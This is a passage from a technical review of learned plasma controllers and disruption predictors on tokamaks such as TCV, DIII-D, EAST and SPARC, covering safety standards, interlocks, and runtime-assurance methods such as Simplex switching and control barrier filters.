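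The whole chain therefore exists, and Zhou and colleagues have shown that the warning is fast enough and that the gas can end a pulse. But they report no case in which the predictor's own alarm triggered the valve to inject gas into a plasma that was about to disrupt, and the combination has not yet been shown to reduce damage on EXL-50U.

The design also has little of the independence that ITER's engineers require. The central control system reads the prediction, compares it with the threshold and triggers the injection. Several of the inputs travel over a data link that originally served plasma control, so the predictor and the controllers can share a sensor fault, as on TCV. The tokamak that runs this predictor has also run a learned controller for vertical position, so the controller and the alarm meant to catch its failures could both be learned.

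In the later series of 251 pulses that Xing and colleagues examined, 38 per cent disrupted. At that rate, if the predictor performed as it did in its test, 1,000 pulses would produce 313 correct warnings, 102 false alarms and 67 missed disruptions, so about three in four alarms would be right. But the missed disruptions would still outnumber the 40 that a machine with a 4 per cent disruption rate would have with no predictor. Better vertical control would probably help EXL-50U more than a better alarm, since vertical displacement caused most of the disruptions whose cause the team identified.

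The next table shows how strongly the value of an alarm depends on the disruption rate. It includes an offline result from Chen and colleagues, whose network for EAST detected 91.7 per cent of disruptions with 2.7 per cent false alarms. Their test contained only 24 disruptions, and the network detected 22 of them.

| Predictor | Disruption rate in the test | Alarms that were right | Alarms that would be right at a 4% rate |
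|---|---|---|---|
| APODIS, 2011–12 (Vega and colleagues) | 32% | 98% | 82% |
| APODIS, 2013–14 (Moreno and colleagues) | 27% | 93% | 59% |
| EAST, offline (Chen and colleagues) | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| EXL-50U (Zhou and colleagues) | 32% | 70% | 17% |

JET's rates in the table are far higher than the 4 per cent for its routine pulses with the earlier wall. A change of wall or experimental programme can alter the base rate several-fold, and a threshold that suited the old rate then does not suit the new one.

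### SPARC's physics-based detectors

SPARC needs a warning system from its first day of operation, but it has no past pulses to learn from. It was still under assembly in May 2026, and Redl (2026), in *Preparation of Boundary Digital twin for SPARC boundary physics operations*, expected operation in 2027. Saperstein, Rea and Sweeney, in *Development of SPARC's Off-Normal Warning system*, explain that SPARC has a small disruption budget and that even mitigated disruptions count against it. On ITER a successfully mitigated disruption does not count, so a false trip does relatively more harm on SPARC.

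Saperstein, Sweeney and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary calibration of an off-normal warning system for SPARC*, handle this trade-off by adding up expected loads. Let U be the load from an unmitigated disruption and f the fraction that remains after mitigation. A trip causes a load of fU whether or not a disruption was coming, because the injection ends the plasma. Waiting causes an expected load of pU. The interlock should therefore trip when p exceeds f, which is the earlier rule with C_false = fU and C_miss = (1 − f)U.

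Over many pulses, with a disruption rate P, a detection rate T and a false-alarm rate F, the expected load per pulse is

D = U [P(1 − T) + fPT + f(1 − P)F]

The three terms are missed disruptions, mitigated disruptions and false trips. The SPARC team tunes its thresholds to minimise a simplified version of this sum. In their example both f and P are 0.1, so a machine without a detector would average 0.1U per pulse. They tested a detector for impurity build-up on data from Alcator C-Mod, a retired tokamak at MIT, and it had a detection rate of about 85 per cent with 12 per cent false alarms. Those figures give 0.034U, a reduction of about two-thirds. More than half of the trips would still be false. The formula leaves out lost operating time, which the team tracks separately.

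For its first campaign, SPARC will rely on physics-based detectors. Each covers one type of event, such as vertical displacement or impurity build-up, and uses measurements that physicists already associate with it. The detector gives every measurement a number of points:

points = 100 w (1 − FPR)^s

FPR is the false-positive rate that a threshold set at the measured value would have had on reference data. Operators can adjust the weight w and the shape s. The detector adds up the points and warns when the total passes a limit. Because the scale comes from reference data, these detectors also learn from examples in a modest sense. Unlike with a neural network, an operator can see which measurement caused a warning and change its weight before the next pulse.

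According to Sweeney and colleagues, the SPARC team plans to add learned detectors once it has validated them on SPARC's own data. Saperstein and colleagues expect these detectors to be more accurate and give better warning times, provided there is enough data. Rea, Sweeney and colleagues offer some support for this in *Research in support of the SPARC Off-Normal Warning System*, which reports a learned predictor that correctly classified every disruption during C-Mod's current ramp-up, with 6 per cent false positives. APODIS also shows that a learned predictor can carry over to a machine with a different wall.

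Thresholds based on physics also have to carry over to a new machine. The team calibrates them on C-Mod and on simulations, and a test in a simulated SPARC-like plasma showed that the simulated physics must improve before the thresholds are appropriate. Starting with physics still makes sense, because an operator can trace a bad points threshold and correct it, whereas APODIS got worse between campaigns and its success rate does not show why.

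The system will be hard to validate whichever detectors come first. Saperstein and colleagues see little opportunity to commission it at high performance, since an unmitigated disruption may be too risky. Once the system acts on its own warnings, nobody can tell whether a plasma it stopped would have disrupted. Operators could find out by running the system without letting it act, as they did at JET, but on SPARC each missed disruption would use up part of the budget.

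SPARC's warning modules will run in the plasma control system. They can steer the plasma away from trouble, start a soft ramp-down or trigger the gas valves. A failure of the control system could therefore disable both the warnings and the control.

### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508, the standard behind ITER's interlocks, provides little support for using a learned detector. Its second edition, from 2010, marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Developers can still use such a technique if they justify it, but the standard also calls for software to be traceable to a written specification, which a trained network lacks. A third edition has been in preparation.

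ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses the question directly. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It grades uses of AI by how close they come to the protective function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from a tokamak |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A learned predictor that fires the gas valve |
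| A2 | Part of that system, without automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic that advises operators |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A network that helps engineers choose thresholds |
| C | Outside the protective function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned plasma controller with a separate interlock |
| D | Outside it and isolated from it | A learned tool for analysing old pulses |

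The tokamak examples are illustrations, not taken from the document. Level C matters most for the split between control and protection. A learned controller behind an independent interlock makes no protective decisions, but if it controls badly, the interlock has to act more often, which means a higher demand rate.

The document also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs further properties and methods, which developers can identify. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A large neural network would be hard to place in Class I, so a predictor at level A1 needs evidence beyond what IEC 61508 describes. The document discusses measures such as a conventional supervisor that keeps the AI's output within set limits. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in draft in 2025 and is meant to turn the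 guidance into requirements.

The integrity levels indicate roughly how much evidence a predictor would need. They were written mainly for equipment that breaks, whereas a predictor can miss a disruption while working as built. If missed disruptions count as failures, even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a predictor to miss fewer than one in ten. APODIS met that requirement in its first campaigns but not in 2013–14, when it missed about one disruption in seven. The EXL-50U predictor missed more than one in six.

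Proving a better figure takes many disruptions. If a detector catches all of n independent disruptions, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. It would need 30 disruptions without a miss to support SIL 1 and about 3,000 to support SIL 3, and the plasmas would have to stay similar throughout. No machine with a tight disruption budget can collect that many. A learned predictor is easier to justify if it can only add trips to those the direct limits trigger. Its errors can then waste pulses and use up mitigation hardware, but they cannot block a trip triggered by the direct limits.

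## Learned controllers on real tokamaks and what was left around them

Learned controllers have operated the magnetic coils of at least five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, EXL-50U and HL-3 in Chengdu, China. Each took over a plasma that conventional control had already formed, and held it for anything from a fifth of a second to the rest of the pulse. The published papers report in detail how accurately the networks controlled the plasma, but most include little about what would have stopped a network that failed.

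### Limits learned in training

Engineers can cap a network's commands directly. On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues used a network that outputs a number between −1 and 1, which software converts into a coil voltage between −180 and 180 volts. Coil currents and the plasma's position are harder to limit, because they depend on the whole sequence of past commands and on how the plasma responds. Most teams have relied on training to keep them within limits.

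The coil controllers described here all came from reinforcement learning. A network controls a simulated plasma, a formula assigns a reward to each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected total

J = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Degrave and colleagues trained TCV's networks to stay within limits by stopping the simulation and giving a large negative reward if a coil current rose too high or the edge safety factor fell too low. The safety factor describes how gently the field lines twist, and a plasma becomes unstable if it is too low. Otherwise, the reward depended on how closely the simulated plasma matched its targets. The team also used early stopping and the negative reward to keep the networks out of conditions that the simulator models poorly.

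A fault in TCV's power supplies can leave them stuck at zero output when a coil current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. After the team penalised currents near zero, the network learned to raise the voltage as the current changed direction.

A penalty makes violations rare in the simulator, but how rare they are on the machine depends on how well the simulator matches it. It is also difficult to teach a network to avoid violations that develop slowly. For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues used γ = 0.9 with steps of 1 millisecond, so a reward 10 milliseconds ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one (0.9¹⁰), and a reward 100 milliseconds ahead for about 0.00003. Training can then teach a network not to lose the plasma's shape in the next few milliseconds, but a coil current that takes two seconds to reach its limit would have almost no influence. Designers can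 address this by penalising every step spent close to the limit.

The EXL-50U reward was simpler. At each step it was the reduction in the plasma's distance from its target height:

r_t = |z_{t−1}| − |z_t|

With γ = 1, these rewards add up to |z₀| − |z_T|, so only the first and last positions matter. Training episodes ended early if the displacement reached 5 centimetres. Losing the plasma therefore reduced the total reward by about 5 centimetres' worth, with no extra penalty, although on the machine it could mean a disruption.

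Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they advise keeping a simpler fallback controller or an interlock system in place during experiments.

### One network for every coil on TCV

The 2022 experiments on TCV gave a network more control over the coils than most later experiments did. A conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current until a preset time, 87.2 milliseconds into the pulse in the main test, when the control system switched to a single network. The network read 34 flux loops, 38 magnetic probes and the currents in 19 coils, and set the voltages of all those coils 10,000 times a second. It replaced the shape reconstruction and the separate control loops for position, current and shape.

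The network had to be small because TCV's control system left only 50 microseconds of each cycle for the calculation. It had about 266,000 parameters. A second, larger network estimated how good each action was, but it was needed only during training.

In the main test, the network raised the plasma current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres vertically and then lowered the current to 70,000 amperes for a safe shutdown. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the typical error was 620 amperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape. Other networks held a plasma heated by neutral beams and held two separate plasmas in the same vessel for 200 milliseconds.

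When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, training unexpectedly produced a controller that made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This solution was safe, but a reward leaves many details open, and training may settle them in ways the designers did not consider.

Degrave and colleagues do not describe the machine protection running on TCV during these pulses, or what would have taken over if the network had failed.

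### Leaving some conventional loops in place on DIII-D

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave a network a more limited job on DIII-D. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) summarise how it worked in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control*. A learned model forecast the likelihood of a tearing mode from the plasma's internal profiles and the actuator settings. The controller used these forecasts to choose targets for the heating beams' power and the plasma's triangularity, which measures how D-shaped the cross-section is. Conventional PID controllers still did the low-level magnetic control.

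A mistake by this network would have produced a bad target, and the conventional loops would have kept controlling the plasma while they tried to follow it. A bad target can still cause a disruption, but this design allows an explicit rule to reject a beam power or shape outside an agreed range before any controller acts on it.

On the same machine, Subbotin and colleagues used a network to replace a lower level of control, the shape loop, including the reconstruction of the plasma's edge. The network read up to 56 magnetic probes and 38 flux loops, along with the coil currents, and sent commands to the 18 shaping coils every 0.25 milliseconds. Operators could leave the separate 20 kHz vertical loop on or turn it off. Because the network could override the standard algorithm in the middle of a pulse, the team tested it at the end of pulses run for other experiments.

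The first test lasted 0.5 seconds, with the vertical loop on. This conventional loop normally stabilises an elongated plasma. In the next pulse, 201382, the network had control for 3 seconds, three times the longest training episode. The operators switched off the vertical loop 3 seconds into the pulse, and the network held the elongated plasma just as well without it until the end.

But in the same pulse, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall, even though the network kept the plasma's centre on target throughout. The plasma expanded because the heating was stronger than in the pulse used for training, which raised the plasma's pressure, and because the network's coil currents were 15 per cent lower in total. An operator who watched only the centre would have seen no problem. Subbotin and colleagues do not describe DIII-D's machine protection, or say whether any system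 was monitoring the gap to the wall.

In response, the team trained a second set of networks on measured temperature and density profiles, scaled by a random factor in each episode. These networks kept the shape error within about 1.5 centimetres, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's centre. The vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself near the divertor, was still off by about 4 centimetres. The new training reduced the drift under the conditions the team tested, but it did not add a limit that would hold under other conditions.

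### Moving targets and missing sensors

A follow-up on DIII-D, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026), tested a network with changing targets and missing sensors. In training, the team randomly removed 30 per cent of the network's magnetic signals in each episode. On the machine, 33 of the 114 probes and loops were out of use. The team identified these before each pulse, so the experiment did not test a sensor failing mid-pulse.

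The network ran in two pulses. In one, it moved the X-point inwards by 5 centimetres as commanded. In the other, the X-point was on average 6.9 centimetres from its target, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 centimetres in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. Engineers have calibrated the conventional reconstruction to absorb it, so removing the reconstruction may also have removed a correction that the simulators did not include. The team compared the network directly with the conventional controller in one of the simulators, and the conventional controller tracked the shape more accurately in every case.

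Sorokin and colleagues present it as an advantage that the network needs no fault detection, backup controllers or mode switching. This is a drawback for protection, because the network receives the average value in place of a missing measurement and gets no signal that the sensor is missing. A fault that would have disturbed a conventional controller may therefore go unnoticed.

The network also produces an estimate of the plasma's shape, which agrees with a full reconstruction to within about 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres. Operators could compare this estimate with the conventional reconstruction during a pulse, although both would rely on the same sensors. The paper does not describe machine protection either.

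### A coil-current trip on EAST

On EAST, a limit outside the network ended the pulse. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang replaced the PID part of the shape controller with a neural network and kept the reconstruction that supplies its errors. The network received 11 errors: eight differences in magnetic flux between the edge and the X-point, two components of the field at the X-point, and the error in the plasma current. It also received the previous 20 sets of errors, because the field from EAST's coils takes more than 20 milliseconds to penetrate the vessel fully. It commanded 12 coil voltages 1,000 times a second, while a separate controller ran the fast coils.

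In pulse 152246, a PID controller held the plasma until 3 seconds, when the network took over and quickly reduced the errors. After 2.06 seconds, the current in one coil exceeded 12,500 amperes, and a protection mechanism ended the pulse. Wang and Wang do not say which protection system acted, or how the plasma behaved as the pulse ended.

The network did not receive coil currents as inputs, and its reward penalised tracking errors and abrupt changes of command but not coil currents. It therefore could not detect that it was approaching the limit, whereas TCV's network received coil current measurements and had trained with limits on those currents.

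A persistent small error could explain the overcurrent. In a superconducting coil, a constant voltage makes the current rise steadily. If the simulator and the machine differed slightly, an error might never quite disappear, and the network would keep applying a voltage to remove it. Wang and Wang instead attribute the problem to data unlike anything in the training. Their remedies were to change the scaling of the X-point signal and to filter out its slowly changing errors before the network received it. The filter is consistent with the persistent-error explanation.

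With the new preprocessing, the network in pulse 152727 stayed in control until the ramp-down, when an overcurrent in a different coil ended the pulse at a plasma current of about 75,000 amperes. In pulse 152845 the network completed the discharge, but the error in the magnetic field at the X-point was about 3.5 times as large as in the first pulse. It also held a plasma at 350,000 amperes after training at 250,000, with a shape error of about 5 centimetres instead of 2. Wang and Wang call the workaround provisional.

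This is the best evidence from a real tokamak that a simple external limit can contain a learned controller. The limit worked even though the designers had not foreseen the failure, because it depended only on a current measurement and a threshold. It did not improve the network's control, and each trip ended the pulse early. *Isoflux plasma shape control under large transient disturbances on EAST via reinforcement learning*, published in 2026, continues the work on learned shape control at EAST.

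### Networks that rely on other networks

The HL-3 experiment used three networks. Wu and colleagues first trained a model of the plasma on records of earlier pulses under PID control, then used it in place of a physics simulator to train the controller. On the machine, a third network, EFITNN, converted the magnetic measurements into six quantities describing the plasma's shape and position. The controller received these and the plasma current, and commanded 17 coil voltages 1,000 times a second. In pulse 12781 it kept control for 400 milliseconds.

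A model learned from data is fast, but it can be badly wrong outside that data. Wu and colleagues trained one on plasmas with currents of 300,000 to 600,000 amperes and tested it at 700,000. In one test pulse, its prediction was off by about 153,000 amperes. Adding two or four pulses at the higher current to the training data cut the error by 90 per cent. In a machine that raises its current in steps, as ITER will, such a model is therefore least reliable on the first pulses at each new level.

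Training the controller took 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage for ITER, where the next pulse may come after as little as 30 minutes. A team that retrained its controller between such pulses would have about eight minutes to check it. Even ITER's fast interlock logic, which has a written specification, took great effort to verify, so most of the safety case would have to depend on the layers around the network.

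EFITNN's results differ from the full reconstruction by less than 1 per cent, but a monitor that used them would share any error in them. An independent monitor would need its own estimate of the plasma's position, or direct limits on quantities such as coil current.

On MAST-U, a network has handled a smaller part of the control problem. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment with learned virtual circuits, which are combinations of coil currents that each change one feature of the plasma's shape. If a network provides these combinations instead of the usual physics-based matrix, engineers can still keep a feedback rule they understand.

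### Fixed windows on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues' network controlled only the plasma's vertical position. It received the plasma's displacement, and in some versions the accumulated error, and commanded the voltage of the vertical control coil. The normal controller ran the plasma before and after a fixed window, and the network kept the plasma stable within that window in more than ten pulses.

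For seven of these pulses, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 under the network. The average error was usually between 1 and 5 millimetres for both. The network used less voltage in all seven pulses, although it was not rewarded for doing so. The two controllers did not control exactly the same plasma, but the windows were adjacent and the plasma current was similar.

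In pulse 20177, the network took over at 550 milliseconds and held the plasma close to the middle for 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted away from its target and oscillated more and more while the network remained in control. At 750 milliseconds the network's control window ended and the normal controller took over again. The plasma then made large vertical movements, which Xing and colleagues exclude from their results because they happened outside the window.

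It is unclear from the pulse how much of this later movement came from the network and how much from the ramp-down itself. Either way, the normal controller received a less steady plasma at 750 milliseconds than it would have at 650. Xing and colleagues describe no rule that would have returned control early, and no separate machine protection. They suggest more robust designs, or controllers that adapt to the changing plasma. An emergency shutdown also depends on the ramp-down, so a controller's success at steady current does not show that it can carry out a soft stop.

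### Simulated controllers and offline design

Several further results come only from simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a network to run the whole current ramp-up of a simulated EAST plasma, including when the plasma leaves the inner wall and forms its X-points. A conventional controller handled vertical stability. In 1,024 test scenarios, the network formed the X-points in 86 per cent and kept them until the end in 58 per cent. For target currents above 300,000 amperes, only 28 per cent lasted to the end, though Adishchev and colleagues believe many of these targets were not feasible without extra heating.

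Their network received the measured coil currents as input, and its reward fell at every step when a coil's current was within 5 per cent of the 12,500-ampere rating. In the three pulses they describe in detail, the highest coil current was between 10,400 and 11,100 amperes. The coil-current limit is what stopped the real EAST pulse, and designers can evidently include it in training once they know it matters.

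Because the reward gave a large bonus for forming the X-points, the network stretched the plasma much faster than the planned targets required. Adishchev and colleagues consider the controller good enough for designing scenarios but not directly applicable to real-time control.

*Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a controller for the HL-3 tokamak that tracked simulated plasmas at three current levels, in one case for one second. The paper labels its tests with the numbers of real pulses, but the controller ran only on a simulator.

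Google DeepMind, which developed the TCV controllers with the Swiss Plasma Center, announced in October 2025 that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC. SPARC is not due to run until 2027, so the two companies cannot yet have tested a controller on it.

A more cautious idea is to use the learned controller only before the pulse. *Active ramp-down control and trajectory design for tokamaks* proposes using it to design a library of ramp-downs. Engineers can then check each one offline, and the control system follows the one that suits the plasma. Adishchev and colleagues cite similar work on TCV, where reinforcement learning helped design ramp-downs that tolerate some uncertainty about the plasma.

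Checking a library of planned curves is far easier than checking how a network would respond to every possible set of measurements. However, a planned curve cannot react, so conventional loops have to correct any deviation, and a fault may leave the plasma in a state that the library does not cover. Planned curves would still suit ITER's emergency pulse termination, which relies on the plasma control system to find a suitable ramp-down.

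### Handover by the clock

On TCV, EAST and EXL-50U, the network took over at a preset time. On DIII-D, it took over towards the end of the pulse, and the vertical loop was switched off at a set time. None of the papers on these experiments describes a test that the plasma had to pass before the handover, or a rule for taking control back if the network did badly.

Handing control to the learned controller at a preset time is reasonable in an experiment, because the operators know roughly what the plasma will look like then. On TCV, the training episodes began from plasmas reconstructed at exactly that point. A preset time is less suitable for handing control back, because a fallback controller can rescue the plasma only from inside its recoverable set, and a timed switch happens whether or not the plasma is still in that set.

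Subbotin and colleagues suggest an alternative for power plants, which will run only a few kinds of pulse. The range of plasmas used in training would define normal operation, and any plasma outside that range would count as a failure and activate machine protection. They did not build such a switch, based on the plasma's state, for the DIII-D experiments.

The table compares the controllers that commanded coils on real machines.

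| Tokamak | What the network commanded | Time in control | Limits in training | What stayed outside the network | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV (Degrave and colleagues) | 19 coils | About 0.9 s | Coil currents, edge safety factor | Conventional controller before handover; protection not described | Small lasting errors in some quantities |
| DIII-D (Subbotin and colleagues) | 18 shaping coils | Up to 3 s | Episode ended at a 16 cm error | Vertical loop, optional; protection not described | Plasma edge moved closer to the wall |
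| DIII-D (Sorokin and colleagues) | Shaping coils | Parts of two pulses | Episode ended if the shape error grew by 8 cm | Protection not described | X-point 6.9 cm off target |
| EAST (Wang and Wang) | 12 coil voltages | 2.06 s, later to the end of a pulse | Abrupt commands penalised; no coil-current limit | Fast coils; trip at 12,500 A | Overcurrent ended two pulses |
| HL-3 (Wu and colleagues) | 17 coils | 0.4 s | – | Learned shape reconstruction | Learned simulator unreliable at higher currents |
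| EXL-50U (Xing and colleagues) | Vertical control coil | 0.2 s in pulse 20177 | Episode ended at 5 cm displacement | Normal controller before and after; protection not described | Worse tracking in ramp-down |

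## How a non-learned layer can bound a learned controller

A switch based on the plasma's state has to act while the fallback controller can still rescue the plasma, so its designers need to know which states the fallback can recover from. Control engineers have studied this problem on many kinds of machine, usually under the name runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. A primary controller proposes a command, and a separate mechanism passes it on or changes it to keep the system safe. If the mechanism is sound, the system stays safe whatever the primary controller proposes. Engineers then don't have to repeat the safety proof when the primary controller changes, which would suit a team that retrains a network between pulses.

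A non-learned layer can end operation, hand control to a fallback controller, or alter each command as little as necessary. Ending operation requires the least knowledge of the system, and altering commands requires the most.

### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is within the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller will keep the system within them. In their example, a car heading at 100 miles per hour for a wall two feet away is in the constraint set but not the safe set, because no braking will prevent the crash. When the given controller is the fallback, the safe set is the recoverable set. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve.

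The vertical instability gives a simple case. Let x be the plasma's displacement, γ its growth rate and u the correction from the coils, expressed as a speed:

dx/dt = γx + u, with |u| ≤ U

If the plasma is above its target (x > 0), the strongest correction is u = −U. The displacement then shrinks only if γx − U < 0, which means x < U/γ. The same argument applies below the target, so the recoverable set is

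|x| < U/γ

At a displacement of exactly U/γ, full correction holds the plasma still but cannot bring it back. Beyond that, the plasma keeps moving away whatever the coils do. The equation ignores the time a coil voltage takes to build up a field at the plasma, so the limits on a real machine are tighter.

### Ending operation

A trip doesn't have to bring the plasma back. It only has to end the pulse before the plasma reaches the wall, at a distance W from the target. Suppose the protective action takes a time τ to work, and until then the controller pushes the plasma outwards with u = +U. If y = x + U/γ, then

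dy/dt = γx + U = γy

so y grows by a factor of exp(γτ) during the delay:

x(τ) + U/γ = (x₀ + U/γ) exp(γτ)

The plasma stays off the wall if x(τ) < W, so the trip must act while

x₀ < (W + U/γ) exp(−γτ) − U/γ

This limit can lie outside the recoverable set. Suppose the growth rate is 20 per second, as on ITER, and the wall is at a displacement of 2U/γ. ITER's pellets arrive about 17 milliseconds after the trigger. If they took effect immediately on arrival, the interlock could trip as late as a displacement of 1.14U/γ, where no controller could recover the plasma. On TCV, with a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the protective action would have to finish within 0.8 milliseconds even if the plasma started exactly on target.

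A trip guarantees that operation ends before the system reaches its limit, whatever the controller does, provided that the sensor is right, the protective action works, and nobody has underestimated the growth rate or the delay. The guarantee applies only to the quantity that the trip measures. It does not cover the harm from stopping, which can be considerable on a tokamak.

### Switching to a fallback controller

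Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to keep operating in a 2001 paper on what is now called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system, a simple controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives three conditions for the switch:

- The monitor must take control away before the system leaves its permitted states.
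- The simple controller must be able to control the system from that point.
- The system must then stay within the permitted states and return to its target.

The states that meet these conditions form the recovery region, and its edge is the switching line. For a linear system, engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that always decreases while the simple controller is running. If the function is quadratic, V = xᵀPx, every region V ≤ c is an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fits inside the permitted states, a system that starts inside it stays there. Engineers choose the largest ellipsoid that fits.

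Sha's case for a simple fallback rests on a rough model of software reliability, R = exp(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on it, t the operating time and k a constant. If kt = 1 and the total effort is 10, a single program with C = 1 has a reliability of 90 per cent. If three teams split that effort to write three programs and the majority output is used, reliability falls to 83 per cent, even if the programs fail independently. A fallback a tenth as complex reaches 98 per cent with half the effort. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a second complex controller may be a poor use of effort.

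Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a verified component checks that the result is in order and that no item has changed. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Checking a control command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the system would remain recoverable after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest.

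Simplex therefore guarantees that the system never leaves its permitted states, even with the worst possible learned controller, if the recovery region is correct for the real system, the monitor's estimate of the state is accurate, and the switch is fast enough. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt or delay the simple controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, addressed this by running the neural network under Linux and the monitor and fallback in a separate real-time environment on the same chip. The monitor can then treat a late command as a failure.

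### How early the switch must act

On an unstable system, the time τ between crossing the switching line and the fallback taking effect decides how much of the recoverable set is usable. It includes measurement, calculation and the switch itself. The worst case is again a controller that applies u = +U throughout, but now the plasma must still be recoverable at the end of the delay, so U/γ replaces W:

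(x₀ + U/γ) exp(γτ) − U/γ < U/γ

Adding U/γ to both sides and dividing by exp(γτ) gives

x₀ + U/γ < (2U/γ) exp(−γτ)

so the monitor must act before |x| reaches

(U/γ)(2exp(−γτ) − 1)

For the TCV plasma, with γ = 1,400 per second and τ = 0.1 milliseconds, γτ is 0.14 and the switching line lies at 74 per cent of U/γ. The line reaches zero when exp(−γτ) = 1/2, which corresponds to a delay of τ = ln2/γ, or about 0.5 milliseconds. With a longer delay there is no guarantee, because a worst-case controller could push even a centred plasma beyond recovery before the fallback took over.

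The same formula gives very different results for other machines. The table uses the highest growth rate reported for each.

| Tokamak | Growth rate (per second) | Switching line with a 1 ms delay | Delay that leaves no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (design) | 20 | 96% of U/γ | 35 ms |
| SPARC (design) | 100 | 81% | 6.9 ms |
| NSTX-U | 120 | 77% | 5.8 ms |
| DIII-D | 400 | 34% | 1.7 ms |
| TCV, elongation 1.9 | 1,400 | none | 0.5 ms |

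On ITER, a switch built from fast gate-array hardware would reduce the range only slightly, but a PLC that took 20 milliseconds would leave only 34 per cent of it.

A practical switching line has to be below 74 per cent, because a monitor that acts exactly there would, in the worst case, leave the plasma at the edge of the recoverable set, where recovery would take infinitely long. Acting at 70 per cent limits the excursion to 96 per cent, and full correction then brings the plasma back to 30 per cent in about 2 milliseconds. If disturbances can push the plasma at a speed of up to D, the line must also fall by D/U, so disturbances equal to 20 per cent of the coils' authority would lower it from 74 to 54 per cent.

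Not every failure is the worst case. If the learned controller fails by sending no correction (u = 0), the line is at exp(−γτ), or 87 per cent. Engineers can also allow the learned controller only a fraction β of the full command and reserve the rest for the fallback. The line is then

(U/γ)((1 + β) exp(−γτ) − β)

With β = 0.5 it rises to 80 per cent, and the longest tolerable delay rises to 0.8 milliseconds. *Praxist* (2026) describes a similar restriction in a simulated control task for a tokamak resembling MAST-U, where the controller can only add bounded corrections to planned coil voltages. The drawback of the restriction is that a controller with half the authority can recover the plasma by itself from only half the range.

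The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned control as soon as the plasma was back inside the switching line, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can itself make a system unstable. The usual remedy is to return control only once the plasma is inside a smaller region, for example below 30 per cent.

### Filtering each command

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only commands that would be unsafe. Its designers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and require every command to satisfy the control barrier condition:

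dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The constant α > 0 sets how fast the system may approach the edge. Multiplying the condition by exp(αt) shows that h exp(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−αt), and h stays positive if it starts positive.

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 and |u| ≤ U

Here u_L is the learned controller's command. If u_L meets both conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that meets them.

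For the plasma example, let h = R² − x², which keeps the plasma within a distance R of its target. Then dh/dt = −2x(γx + u), and for x > 0 the condition becomes

u ≤ α(R² − x²)/(2x) − γx

At the edge, x = R, this requires u ≤ −γR, which the coils can deliver only if R ≤ U/γ. The filter therefore cannot protect a region larger than the recoverable set. The table shows results for R = 0.9U/γ.

| Displacement (% of U/γ) | Permitted command, α = γ | Permitted command, α = 10γ |
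|---|---|---|
| 20 | any | any |
| 50 | at most 6% of U outwards | any |
| 80 | at least 69% of U inwards | at most 26% of U outwards |
| 90 | at least 90% of U inwards | at least 90% of U inwards |

A larger α leaves the controller more freedom, but the filter then intervenes later and has to correct more sharply near the edge.

The guarantee assumes that the model is correct, the measurements are accurate, the problem always has a solution, and the computer finds it in time. It also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until the next cycle. With α = 10γ, the filter permits a command of 26 per cent outwards at a displacement of 80 per cent. If the controller holds that command for 0.1 milliseconds on TCV, the plasma reaches 96 per cent, beyond the chosen limit of 90 per cent. A filter that predicted the whole cycle would require a command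 of at least 13 per cent inwards.

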